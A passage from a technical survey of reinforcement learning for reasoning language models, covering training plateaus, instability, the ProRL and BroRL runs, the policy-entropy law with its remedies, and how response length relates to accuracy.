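Some apparent plateaus are only slow progress. On a log-linear curve that gains 15 points per tenfold increase in steps, the 500 steps from 300 to 800 add 6.4 points, while the 500 steps from 3,000 to 3,500 add 1 point. The second stretch looks flat on a linear axis, although the run is still following the same curve.

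### Instability that looks like a limit

ScaleRL's baseline became unstable at about 3,500 GPU-hours, with more than 10 per cent of answers truncated. Changing only the clipping limit, the logits or the loss kept it stable for up to twice as long. The model could therefore learn more from those problems than it had when the baseline stopped improving.

Khatri and colleagues point out that truncated answers reduce the effective batch size. A smaller batch probably doesn't fully explain the breakdown, because losing 10 per cent of 768 answers leaves 691, and the full ScaleRL recipe trained well with a batch of 512. The three changes that helped all affect how training handles tokens whose probability differs between the generators and the trainers. Those differences may have caused the breakdown, and the rise in truncation may have been an early symptom.

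Truncation is still a useful warning sign. With batches of 768 answers, truncation rates of 10 to 15 per cent typically destabilised training, and performance didn't recover without intervention. In ScaleRL's standard runs on the 8B model, the rate stayed below 5 per cent for over 90 per cent of training, and on the larger Scout model it stayed below 2 per cent throughout. ScaleRL keeps the rate low by interrupting long answers. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, it inserts an instruction to stop thinking and give a final answer.

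Restarting an unstable run from an earlier checkpoint doesn't always work, as the GSPO runs on Scout showed. A plausible reason, from Microsoft AI's work on MAI-Thinking-1, is that a fault can be present in the parameters many steps before performance collapses, so a checkpoint that looks healthy may already contain it.

Microsoft AI's solution was self-distillation. The team collected about a million successful answers that the model had produced during RL, trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model to imitate them, and resumed RL from there. This gave the new model the reasoning without the damaged parameters. Including answers from very early checkpoints lowered performance, and using only the last checkpoint gave weaker results once RL resumed, possibly because those answers were less varied.

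The team also worked to prevent collapses. Most of its measures reduce the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them:

- Both sides use the same 16-bit number format, which gave smaller discrepancies than the lower-precision formats the team tried.
- The model sends each token through 8 of 512 expert subnetworks, and the trainer reuses the generator's choice of experts.
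- The generator samples only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 97 per cent, and the trainer applies the same restriction. Without it, training diverged within a few steps.
- The trainer discards answers from a model version more than eight releases old, which is 40 gradient steps.

If a token in a wrong answer becomes far more probable before the update, GRPO doesn't clip its ratio, so that the update can correct the error. Microsoft AI found that a few such tokens could produce enormous gradients, so it now drops any token whose ratio exceeds 50. It also adjusts the clipping limit during training to keep policy entropy near a target.

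As answers grew longer, the model began mixing foreign words into its English reasoning, one warning sign that coincided with larger discrepancies between generator and trainer. Microsoft AI added a reward for staying in English. Developers who watch only the pass rate would miss this sign and the rise in truncation until the run was already failing.

### Running out of useful prompts

A stable run can also slow down as zero-variance prompts, whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, become more common. At a pass rate of either 99 or 1 per cent, 16 answers include both right and wrong ones only 15 per cent of the time, but 512 answers do so 99 per cent of the time. Sampling more answers can therefore make a prompt useful again, though it takes more compute.

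Liu and colleagues measured this effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 16 answers per prompt, 41 per cent of the answers were usable for training because they belonged to groups containing both correct and incorrect answers. With 512 answers per prompt, 62 per cent were usable. The other 38 per cent came from prompts on which all 512 answers had the same result, so the model's pass rate on each was probably below 0.6 per cent or above 99.4 per cent. Sampling more answers would recover few of these prompts, so new problems would be a better use of compute.

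Microsoft AI instead started with a collection of more than 5 million problems in mathematics, science and competitive programming, almost 100 times as many as Khatri and colleagues used. For each problem, the system first samples 16 answers and continues only if between 5 and 80 per cent are correct. It then samples enough further answers to make a group of 128, and trains on the group only if between 10 and 80 per cent are correct. Problems that are too hard or too easy therefore use 16 answers instead of 128.

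This kind of exhaustion is easy to check for, because the training system already records the rewards. If the share of mixed groups stays steady while the held-out pass rate flattens, a shortage of useful prompts is probably not the cause of the plateau.

### ProRL and its successors

NVIDIA used ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) to test whether a model would keep improving with much longer training. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained for about 2,000 steps using 16,000 GPU-hours, and the resulting small model rivalled larger ones on some benchmarks.

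ProRL penalises the model for drifting away from a frozen reference copy. The penalty helps stability, but it increasingly holds the model back in a long run because the reference is still the model from the start of training. NVIDIA therefore periodically replaces the reference with the current model. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a second version that does this every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the validation score stalls. The second version also switches a penalty for long answers on and off, for example on for 100 updates and off for 500, so that the model doesn't get stuck at one answer length.

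NVIDIA trained this version for 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles, and claimed that performance kept improving with more steps. Liu and colleagues, most of them also at NVIDIA, later wrote that the 3,000-step model had reached a plateau. They continued training it in two ways on 64 GPUs. One run kept the ProRL recipe, with 16 answers per prompt, while the other, BroRL (broadened reinforcement learning), used 512. The table combines their scores with those in NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, which reports a longer BroRL run. Reasoning Gym is a collection of automatically checked reasoning tasks.

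| Training | Added hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 2,000 steps | | 60.14 | 51.43 | 59.06 |
| ProRL, 3,000 steps | | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL, 225 more steps | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| ProRL, 535 more steps | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| BroRL, 107 more steps | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| BroRL, 134 more steps | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
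| BroRL, 419 more steps | 393.9 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

The evidence for a plateau at 3,000 steps is weak. Between 2,000 and 3,000 steps, the three scores rose by 1.5 points on average. If they had kept rising linearly with the logarithm of steps, the next 535 steps would have added about 0.6 points, but they added 0.4. The comparison is rough because NVIDIA cut the maximum context length from 16,000 tokens to 8,000 for the third thousand steps, then restored it. Still, a difference of 0.2 points is too small to show that the trend had ended. The drop of 0.65 points on Reasoning Gym late in the ProRL run is better evidence of a problem, though it rests on two checkpoints.

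After 122.8 hours, BroRL led the 133.8-hour ProRL run by 0.8 points in mathematics, 0.7 in code and 1.4 on Reasoning Gym. In a separate test at equal compute, covering more than 10,000 problem instances, Liu and colleagues found an average lead of 0.33 points. They report a very small p-value, but the test compares two finished models and doesn't account for chance differences between repeated training runs. On a few benchmarks neither method made consistent progress, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 answers may be too few for some hard problems.

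### Why more answers per prompt might help

Liu and colleagues explain the improvement with a simplified model in which each answer is a single token. The update raises the probability of sampled correct tokens and lowers that of sampled wrong ones. If Q is the total probability of all correct tokens, one update changes it by

ΔQ = (η/N) × [(R_c − S)(1 − Q)A_2 + (S − R_w)Q B_2 + S(Q U_neg − (1 − Q)U_pos)]

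Here η is the step size, N the number of samples, and R_c and R_w the rewards for correct and wrong tokens. S is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each weighted by the token's probability. A_2 and B_2 are the sums of squared probabilities of the sampled correct and wrong tokens, and U_pos and U_neg are the same sums for the unsampled correct and wrong tokens.

The first two terms are never negative, but the third can be. If S is positive, the update pushes down every token that wasn't sampled, including correct ones. Taking more samples shrinks the third term because fewer tokens go unsampled. A token with a probability of 1 per cent has an 85 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 samples, but only a 0.6 per cent chance with 512. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, small samples caused some correct tokens to lose probability, and very large samples prevented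 this.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to real training. Answers run to thousands of tokens and soon diverge, so even with 512 answers, most later token choices have only one sample each. Both recipes leave nearly all possible answers unsampled.

A simpler explanation is that BroRL used larger batches. After filtering, each ProRL step used 512 prompts with 16 answers each, for a total of 8,192 answers. Each BroRL step used 128 prompts with 512 answers each, for a total of 65,536, eight times as many. Liu and colleagues also raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a factor of about 2.8. This explanation fits the ScaleRL experiments, in which larger batches improved benchmark scores but, at a fixed batch size, varying the number of answers per prompt between 8 and 32 made little difference. A run with 4,096 prompts and 16 answers each would match BroRL's batch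 size and could help distinguish between the two explanations. Liu and colleagues didn't report such a run, and they acknowledge that they didn't test any number of answers per prompt between 16 and 512.

BroRL also used the hardware better, because generating many answers to the same prompt together raised the speed from 36.5 to 72.4 answers per second. This speed and the higher share of mixed groups let BroRL train on about 8.8 million usable answers in 122.8 hours, while ProRL trained on 4.4 million in 133.8 hours. Part of BroRL's lead may come from training on twice as many usable answers.

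NVIDIA concludes that plateaus come from insufficient exploration and not from fundamental limits of RL, but its results support only the narrower claim that this model could still improve under a different recipe. BroRL may also plateau. Its Reasoning Gym score rose by 1.4 points in the first 98 hours and by only 0.7 in the next 296, although its code score was still climbing quickly. NVIDIA has no ProRL run of the same length, so the largest gains it reports, such as 3.9 points in code, compare 394 hours of BroRL with 134 hours of ProRL.

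### The long climbs of MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 is far larger than the ProRL model, with about 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token. Microsoft AI plots the model's pass@1 over the course of training and describes the climbs as log-linear. The plots cover AIME 2025, a hard subset of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. For the first two benchmarks, each point averages three neighbouring checkpoints, which smooths out short dips.

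Microsoft AI's gains lasted so long partly because it began RL with a model that had not been trained on written-out reasoning. NVIDIA started from a small model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and Khatri and colleagues started from a model trained on worked solutions. Those models had made some of their progress before RL began, so their curves start closer to the top.

Training conditions also changed during the climb in mathematics, science and programming. A second plot marks where the team restarted training by self-distillation, sometimes after a collapse and sometimes to move to a newer pretrained model. The maximum answer length rose in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Several of these changes probably raised the level that the model was approaching.

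As answers get longer during training, a late step can use much more compute than an early one. A line that is straight when plotted against the logarithm of steps would then bend downwards when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Gains on AIME 2025 must slow soon because the finished model already scores 97.0 per cent, which is less than one wrong answer on 30 problems. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, a straight line would reach 100 per cent with only 1.6 times as much compute. If the score stops rising there, the benchmark is saturated and the plateau gives no information about the recipe. The hard LiveCodeBench problems and SWE-bench Verified, where the finished model scores 73.5 per cent, leave more room to measure further progress.

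### Whether continued gains rule out an asymptote

The disagreement is about whether a run under fixed conditions approaches a level below 1. The asymptotes fitted to ScaleRL runs apply only under those conditions, and changing the batch size or the generation budget moved them.

The extended runs all changed their training conditions. BroRL changed the number of answers per prompt, the batch size and the learning rate, and Microsoft AI changed the base model and the answer length. Their continued gains are good evidence that a plateau in one run need not be permanent, but each set of conditions could still have a finite asymptote. A run would refute that only if it kept the same model, data and settings and rose clearly above the asymptote fitted to its earlier part, which none of these runs did.

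Changes scheduled in advance are a borderline case. ProRL v2 resets its reference model by a fixed rule, so a developer could treat the whole schedule as one recipe and fit one curve to it. Microsoft AI's changes depended partly on when runs collapsed and when new base models became available, so they could not have been predicted from a curve fitted to early results.

A series of runs that each level off can also produce a straight line overall. Suppose a team's first recipe levels off at 50 per cent after 1,000 GPU-hours, an improved one at 65 per cent after 10,000, and a third at 80 per cent after 100,000. The best result then rises by 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. Extending that line to a million hours means predicting that the team will find a better fourth recipe in time, because more compute alone would not raise the third recipe's result above 80 per cent.

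## Policy entropy as a predictor of the final level

Policy entropy measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. By the time a run levels off, the model has often become almost certain. In 2025, researchers in China proposed a formula that predicts a run's final score from its entropy. The formula fits ordinary GRPO runs closely but fails when developers change the training recipe to keep entropy high.

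### Measuring policy entropy

Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability p to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy at that point is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary and the logarithm is natural. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, the highest value for two tokens. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.50, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Policy entropy is the average of these values over all positions in the model's own answers. Taking exp(H) turns entropy into an equivalent number of equally likely tokens, which is 2, 1.65 and 1.06 in the three cases.

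RL lowers entropy when it rewards answers the model already favours. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the more likely token leads to the correct answer, the update raises its probability and entropy falls. If the less likely token is the right one, the update first makes the two probabilities more equal, so entropy rises. The first case is more common because a pretrained model usually favours the right tokens on problems it can solve.

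Low entropy then slows further learning. The update to the correct token's logit (the score behind its probability) is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the token's probability. This product is 0.16 when q is 0.2 and about 0.01 when q is 0.01, so a model that is nearly certain of a wrong token learns the correct one about 16 times more slowly than a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.2. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a general result that policy entropy limits the size of the gradient.

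### The exponential law

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted the validation score R with

R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants for a given model and set of training problems. Entropy can't be negative, so exp(H) is at least 1 and the score can't exceed b − a. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, the score is 0.34 at an entropy of 0.6, 0.48 at 0.1 and 0.50 at zero. A run whose entropy has fallen to 0.1 has only 2 points left to gain.

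The evidence comes from 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. Cui and colleagues trained them on mathematics and coding without an entropy bonus or a penalty for drifting from a reference model. On average, 76 per cent of the gain in score and 73 per cent of the drop in entropy occurred within the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By 800 updates, both figures were above 90 per cent. The two-parameter curve closely followed the scores in every run.

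To test how well the law forecasts, Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, about 15 per cent of each run, and predicted the next 200. The typical error over those 200 steps was 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. At the final step, the error was 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding.

The forecast extends to step 236, or 6.6 times the length of the fit, which is much further than forecasts from compute curves extend. But the two aren't comparable, because the law's only input is entropy. Predicting the score at step 150 requires the entropy at step 150, which a developer learns only by training that far. The limit b − a avoids this problem because it assumes that entropy falls to zero. The runs had also probably made most of their gain before the forecast began. If they followed the average pattern, they had made more than three-quarters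 of it by step 36.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the constants a and b changed roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. Cui and colleagues suggest using this trend to predict a larger model's final score from smaller ones. On the 7-billion-parameter model, three algorithms that calculate advantages differently produced the same curve, while different training data changed it. Cui and colleagues conclude that the constants depend on the model and data, not on the algorithm. They caution that the law may not be universal, because other groups had seen different entropy patterns with other models or with off-policy data.

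### Why entropy falls

The cause of the decline follows from the way a model turns logits into probabilities. If an update changes the logits by small amounts Δz, each probability changes by p × (Δz − m), where m is the average of Δz weighted by the probabilities. Substituting this into the formula for entropy, and using the fact that the changes in probability sum to zero, gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

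The covariance is positive when the logits that rise most belong to tokens that were already likely. In the basic policy-gradient method, Δz is η × p × A, where η is the learning rate and A the advantage. The change in entropy is then

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, p × A)

For natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the update, the p multiplying the advantage drops out, leaving the covariance between log-probability and advantage. In both versions, entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages and rises when unlikely tokens do.

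In the two-token example, if the token with a probability of 0.8 earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, the mean reward is 0.8 and the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8. With a learning rate of 1, the logits change by +0.16 and −0.16. The covariance is 0.071, so the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.071. The new probabilities are 0.846 and 0.154, and entropy falls from 0.500 to 0.429, as predicted. If the less likely token earns the reward instead, the formula predicts a rise of 0.071 and the actual rise is 0.069.

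Cui and colleagues checked this on a Qwen2.5 model. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely resembled the curve of the drop in entropy per step. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence was a better guide to correctness. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) found that a similar calculation predicted the direction of the entropy change between neighbouring checkpoints 95.5 per cent of the time, excluding a run that had collapsed. The explanation of why entropy falls is therefore well supported, but it doesn't establish that the fall limits the score.

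### Bonuses, penalties and clipping

The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a small multiple of the entropy to the quantity that training maximises. Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 did little, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady but didn't score better than the other methods they tried. A penalty for drifting from the reference model also steadied entropy but lowered the scores. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) describes text from a model with exploding entropy as disordered and incoherent.

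Cui and colleagues then targeted the tokens with the highest covariance. They subtracted the batch average from each token's log-probability and advantage, then multiplied the two results to give the token a value. At the first training step, the mean value was only 0.003, but the top 0.02 per cent of tokens averaged 5.65. The top half of the tokens averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. Because the positive and negative values nearly cancelled, changing a few extreme tokens can noticeably change the mean.

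Clip-Cov, the first of the two methods, randomly picks 0.02 per cent of the tokens, all with values between 1 and 5, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-ranked tokens in the update but penalises any change in their probabilities. The penalty applied to 0.2 per cent of tokens on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02 per cent on the 32-billion-parameter model.

DAPO's simpler method is to raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. A token in a correct answer that starts at a probability of 0.01 can then reach 0.0128, instead of 0.012, before it stops contributing. The limit doesn't affect a token that starts at 0.9, because its probability can't rise by 20 per cent. Raising the limit therefore helps only the less likely tokens, which makes the distribution flatter.

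The lower clipping limit instead raises entropy, because it keeps unlikely tokens in wrong answers from losing more probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms both effects by theory and experiment.

Rounding errors can cancel the effect of DAPO's higher upper clipping limit. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before it calculates the clipping ratio, which makes the ratio too high on average. Tokens in correct answers then reach the upper limit too early, and tokens in wrong answers reach the lower limit too late. Both errors reduce entropy. Avoiding these errors may be one reason that 32-bit logits helped ScaleRL's baseline.

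Cui and colleagues compared the methods on seven mathematics benchmarks. Their published averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores by up to 1.3 points, so the table gives both.

| Method | 7B, published average | 7B, plain mean | 32B, published average | 32B, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| GRPO with upper limit of 1.28 | 38.8 | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
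| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 41.1 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. On the 32-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov raised the AIME 2024 score from 21.8 to 36.8 per cent, a gain far larger than the sampling error. Raising the clipping limit helped early on, but training later became unstable and scores declined. On the smaller model, the gains are about 2 points and the results don't include the spread between repeated runs, so the ranking of methods could be due to chance.

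### Whether the law survives a change of recipe

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of mathematics problems with many variants of GRPO. The table shows the final entropy of some of these runs and their average percentage scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Variant | Final entropy | pass@1 | pass@64 |
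|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Upper limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Lower limit reduced to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Bonus that keeps entropy near its starting value | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Only tokens with advantages of 0 or more | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Only tokens with advantages of 0 or less | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

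The final entropies of the last two runs differ by a factor of 60, but their pass@1 scores are only 0.4 points apart. Pass@64 is lowest in the runs with almost no entropy, so entropy seems to matter more for the variety of solutions than for the average score.

The run with the bonus directly tests the law. Before RL, the model had an entropy of 0.366 and a score of 20.4 per cent. Fitting Cui and colleagues' curve to that point and the GRPO result gives a = 58.1 and b = 104.1, with scores in per cent. At the bonus run's entropy of 0.309, the curve predicts a score of 25, but the run scored 45.4. The model improved as much as it did under GRPO while losing little entropy.

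The paper that proposed the law limited it to runs without entropy control, so this doesn't contradict it. It does count against the paper's interpretation that a model trades entropy for performance. In an ordinary run, entropy falls while the score rises, and both level off at about the same time, so a smooth curve can link them even if neither causes the other.

In experiments by Yu and colleagues, entropy was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones. This difference could produce part of the link between entropy and accuracy. Suppose entropy is 0.6 in wrong answers and 0.2 in correct ones, and neither value changes during training. As the pass rate rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the average entropy falls from 0.48 to 0.32 because fewer answers are wrong. In this example, keeping entropy higher would not improve accuracy.

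The study also compared six training objectives on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The ranking by accuracy didn't match the ranking by entropy, and it changed with the model and the benchmark. GTPO, a variant of GRPO, brought entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model solved 71 per cent of MATH-500. Clip-Cov had the best average on the smaller model, but on the larger one its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps. The study used one seed per run and trained only a small set of added parameters, so its exact rankings may not hold elsewhere.

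In the ScaleRL experiments, the runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 answers had nearly identical entropy at each step, despite a large gap in their benchmark scores. A developer who knew only the entropy could not have told the two runs apart.

### Whether higher entropy raises the final level

On the 32-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov finished about 6 points above a GRPO run that had levelled off. Delay alone can't explain that lead, because a controlled run that only took longer to reach the same level should never clearly surpass an ordinary run that had stopped improving. Cui and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more because pretraining has given them more to explore. In Jin and colleagues' experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping entropy near its starting value raised the average by only 0.4 points, and KL-Cov lowered it.

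Petrenko and colleagues make the best case for preserving entropy. Across repeated runs with different seeds, they found that low entropy during most of training was associated with lower test accuracy, while a difference only in the final steps hardly mattered. This fits the idea that a model needs varied answers while it is still finding better methods, and can safely become more certain afterwards. Their models also remained easier to train on new tasks.

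However, one of their measures exaggerates the connection. At many checkpoints, they compare accuracy with the sum of the entropy at every step so far. This sum can only grow during a run, and accuracy usually grows too, so the two would correlate even if entropy had no effect. Comparing runs at the same step avoids this problem, and the runs whose entropy collapsed early still did worse in that comparison.

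Fitted asymptotes would help to distinguish a higher final level from a slower approach. In the ScaleRL tests of DAPO, the asymptote first rose and then fell as the upper clipping limit increased. A higher limit generally means more entropy, which suggests that entropy can be too high. Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy they imposed and the resulting performance, and left open whether an optimal value exists. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) claims that steering entropy along a chosen curve allows continual improvement without saturation. Establishing this would require gains that continue well beyond the point where an ordinary run levels off.

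### Easy and hard problems

How best to handle entropy also depends on how hard the problems are for the model. In the *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved them before RL. It solved the easy problems in 30 to 60 per cent of attempts and the hard ones in at most 6.25 per cent. They then trained on each set with and without an entropy bonus and a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

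On the easy set, using both terms gave the highest reward, because without enough entropy the policy became too deterministic early in training and stopped improving. On the hard set, the same terms made training unstable, and removing both gave a higher reward. The entropy bonus alone could make both entropy and answer length grow uncontrollably.

The covariance result helps explain the difference. On easy problems, the model's likely answers are often correct, so the reward strongly lowers entropy and the entropy bonus offsets this. On hard problems, the reward lowers entropy less. Many groups also contain no correct answer, so the reward provides no gradient while the bonus continues to raise entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes a similar danger, in which the entropy term overwhelms the advantage signal.

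Cheng, Xie and colleagues tested this partly by switching off the two terms for groups whose answers all earned the same reward. This made training more stable, but the reward was still lower than with the terms removed for every group. On mixtures of easy and hard problems, training was most stable with neither term. A developer who adds an entropy bonus because it helped on easy problems could therefore destabilise a run on a harder set.

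## Response length during training and its link to accuracy

A model's answers often grow longer during RL while its pass rate rises. Researchers disagree about whether the extra reasoning produces the gain in accuracy or is partly a side effect of the loss formula. The question also matters for compute curves, because longer answers make each training step use more compute.

### Longer answers in R1-Zero

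In the best-known example, from *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps while its answers grew steadily longer. The paper reports reasoning that runs from hundreds to thousands of tokens. At one point the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often as it rechecked earlier reasoning. Training rewarded only correct answers and the required format, never length, and the paper describes the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation".

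Near the end of the run, at step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The model's parameters were almost the same just before and after the change, so the jump is good evidence that room for longer answers raised accuracy. The model may not have gained any new skill, though. Suppose 10 per cent of answers had been hitting the old limit of 32,768 tokens and would have run to 50,000 on average. Raising the limit would add about 1,700 tokens to the mean length and give all those answers a chance to be correct.

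For the first 8,200 steps, the only evidence of a link is that response length and accuracy rose together. DeepSeek also measured them on different problems, using the training set for length and AIME for accuracy.

### How the loss can lengthen wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that a bias in GRPO may cause some of this growth. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers, so each token's share of the advantage is divided by the answer's length. For a problem with 4 correct answers out of 16, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, and each token receives the following weight:

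| Answer | 100 tokens long | 1,000 tokens long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |
| Wrong | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

Suppose two wrong answers begin with the same mistaken reasoning, but one stops after 100 tokens and the other continues to 1,000. The update should favour neither, but it penalises stopping ten times as strongly as continuing. The model therefore learns to keep writing after it has gone wrong. When both answers are correct, the update favours the shorter one.

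The change in average length is harder to predict. Within a group, correct and wrong answers have the same total weight (4 × 1.73 and 12 × 0.58 are both about 6.9). In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) expect low accuracy to lengthen answers and high accuracy to shorten them, but they consider the effect fairly small in GRPO because the two sides roughly balance.

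It is also uncertain whether R1-Zero had this bias. Liu, Chen and colleagues analyse the GRPO formula from *DeepSeekMath*, but the one printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length. The printed version may be a simplification of the formula used in training. If DeepSeek trained with the printed version, R1-Zero's answers must have grown longer for another reason.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same bias in five open-source implementations of PPO, which divide by response length although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that the division came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because all sequences have the same length. Several groups had reproduced R1-Zero's growth in response length with PPO, but at least two used code with this error, so their results don't rule out the bias as a cause.

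PPO can also discourage long answers. It usually subtracts a penalty at every token for drifting from the reference model, so a long answer accumulates a larger total penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may keep answers from getting longer.

### Training without the length term

To remove the bias, Liu, Chen and colleagues replaced the answer's length with a constant, such as the generation budget, and called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). They compared it with ordinary GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using problems from MATH.

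In both runs, answers grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's answers kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's grew much less. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics gave a similar result. These experiments partly support both readings, because the early growth remained after the correction but much of the late growth disappeared.

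However, Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can affect length too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the length term. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested this division on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With the division, answers grew faster and stayed longer, and the reward stalled after reaching about 0.1. Length followed the same pattern as in that run when the model learned only from wrong answers, but followed the run without the division when it learned only from correct ones, so wrong answers were responsible for the early growth.

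The ScaleRL experiments suggest that the length bias has little effect on the final pass rate. ScaleRL averages the loss by prompt, which avoids the bias within each group, but switching back to averaging by answer hardly changed the asymptote. This fits the finding that Dr. GRPO reduces token use rather than raising accuracy.

### When length and accuracy move apart

Accuracy can improve during training while answers get shorter, which suggests that longer reasoning may not be the main cause of better scores. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) keeps easier problems in the training mix to discourage long answers. During the first stage of training, the average length fell while accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 33 to 70 per cent. Some of the gain may come from answers that now finished in time, since more than 15 per cent had been hitting the 16,000-token limit at the start.

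The reward can also change response length without changing accuracy much. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained models to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Answers shortened quickly when only the final result earned a reward, but kept roughly their original length when the format earned one too. Both models ended with similar accuracy. Nearly all the longer answers contained Python code, but the model didn't work through the code to get its result, so much of the extra text was probably useless.

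Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Like GRPO, GSPO divides by length, but it clips whole answers, and with a raised upper clipping limit it discards more wrong answers than correct ones. The remaining correct answers dominate the update, which favours shorter answers.

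LUSPO, a correction to GSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length. It made answers grow faster and raised AIME 2024 scores above GSPO's by up to 2.9 points on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.9 points on a 30-billion-parameter one. This suggests that shortening answers too much can hurt accuracy, although the gains are only about one and two problems out of 30, respectively. On the visual benchmark MathVista-Mini, LUSPO beat GRPO by up to 1.6 points and GSPO by 0.5. If both figures come from the same LUSPO run, GSPO beat GRPO by about a point even though GSPO's answers shrank.

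Response length also depends on the training problems. Under GSPO, it collapsed when the model trained only on a collection of visual questions, but grew when Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems. Longer answers presumably earned more reward on the harder problems, as the first reading predicts.

*SortedRL* (2026) found that length and performance rose together over a whole run, but longer answers within a batch tended to score lower. On mathematics, the model's improvements also tended to come while length was falling. Harder problems need more steps, and long answers are more likely to hit the length limit, so a developer can't infer the value of longer reasoning by comparing the scores of long and short answers in one batch.

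*Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) controls for difficulty by tracking a fixed set of easy questions through training. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on these questions stayed about level while the answers kept getting longer. To measure the wasted tokens, the paper compares later checkpoints with the one that reached a required accuracy using the fewest tokens. If the required accuracy is 100 per cent, longer answers can't improve the measured score. These results are strong evidence of wasted tokens on easy questions, but the same tendency to reason at length could still help on hard ones.

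### A larger generation budget

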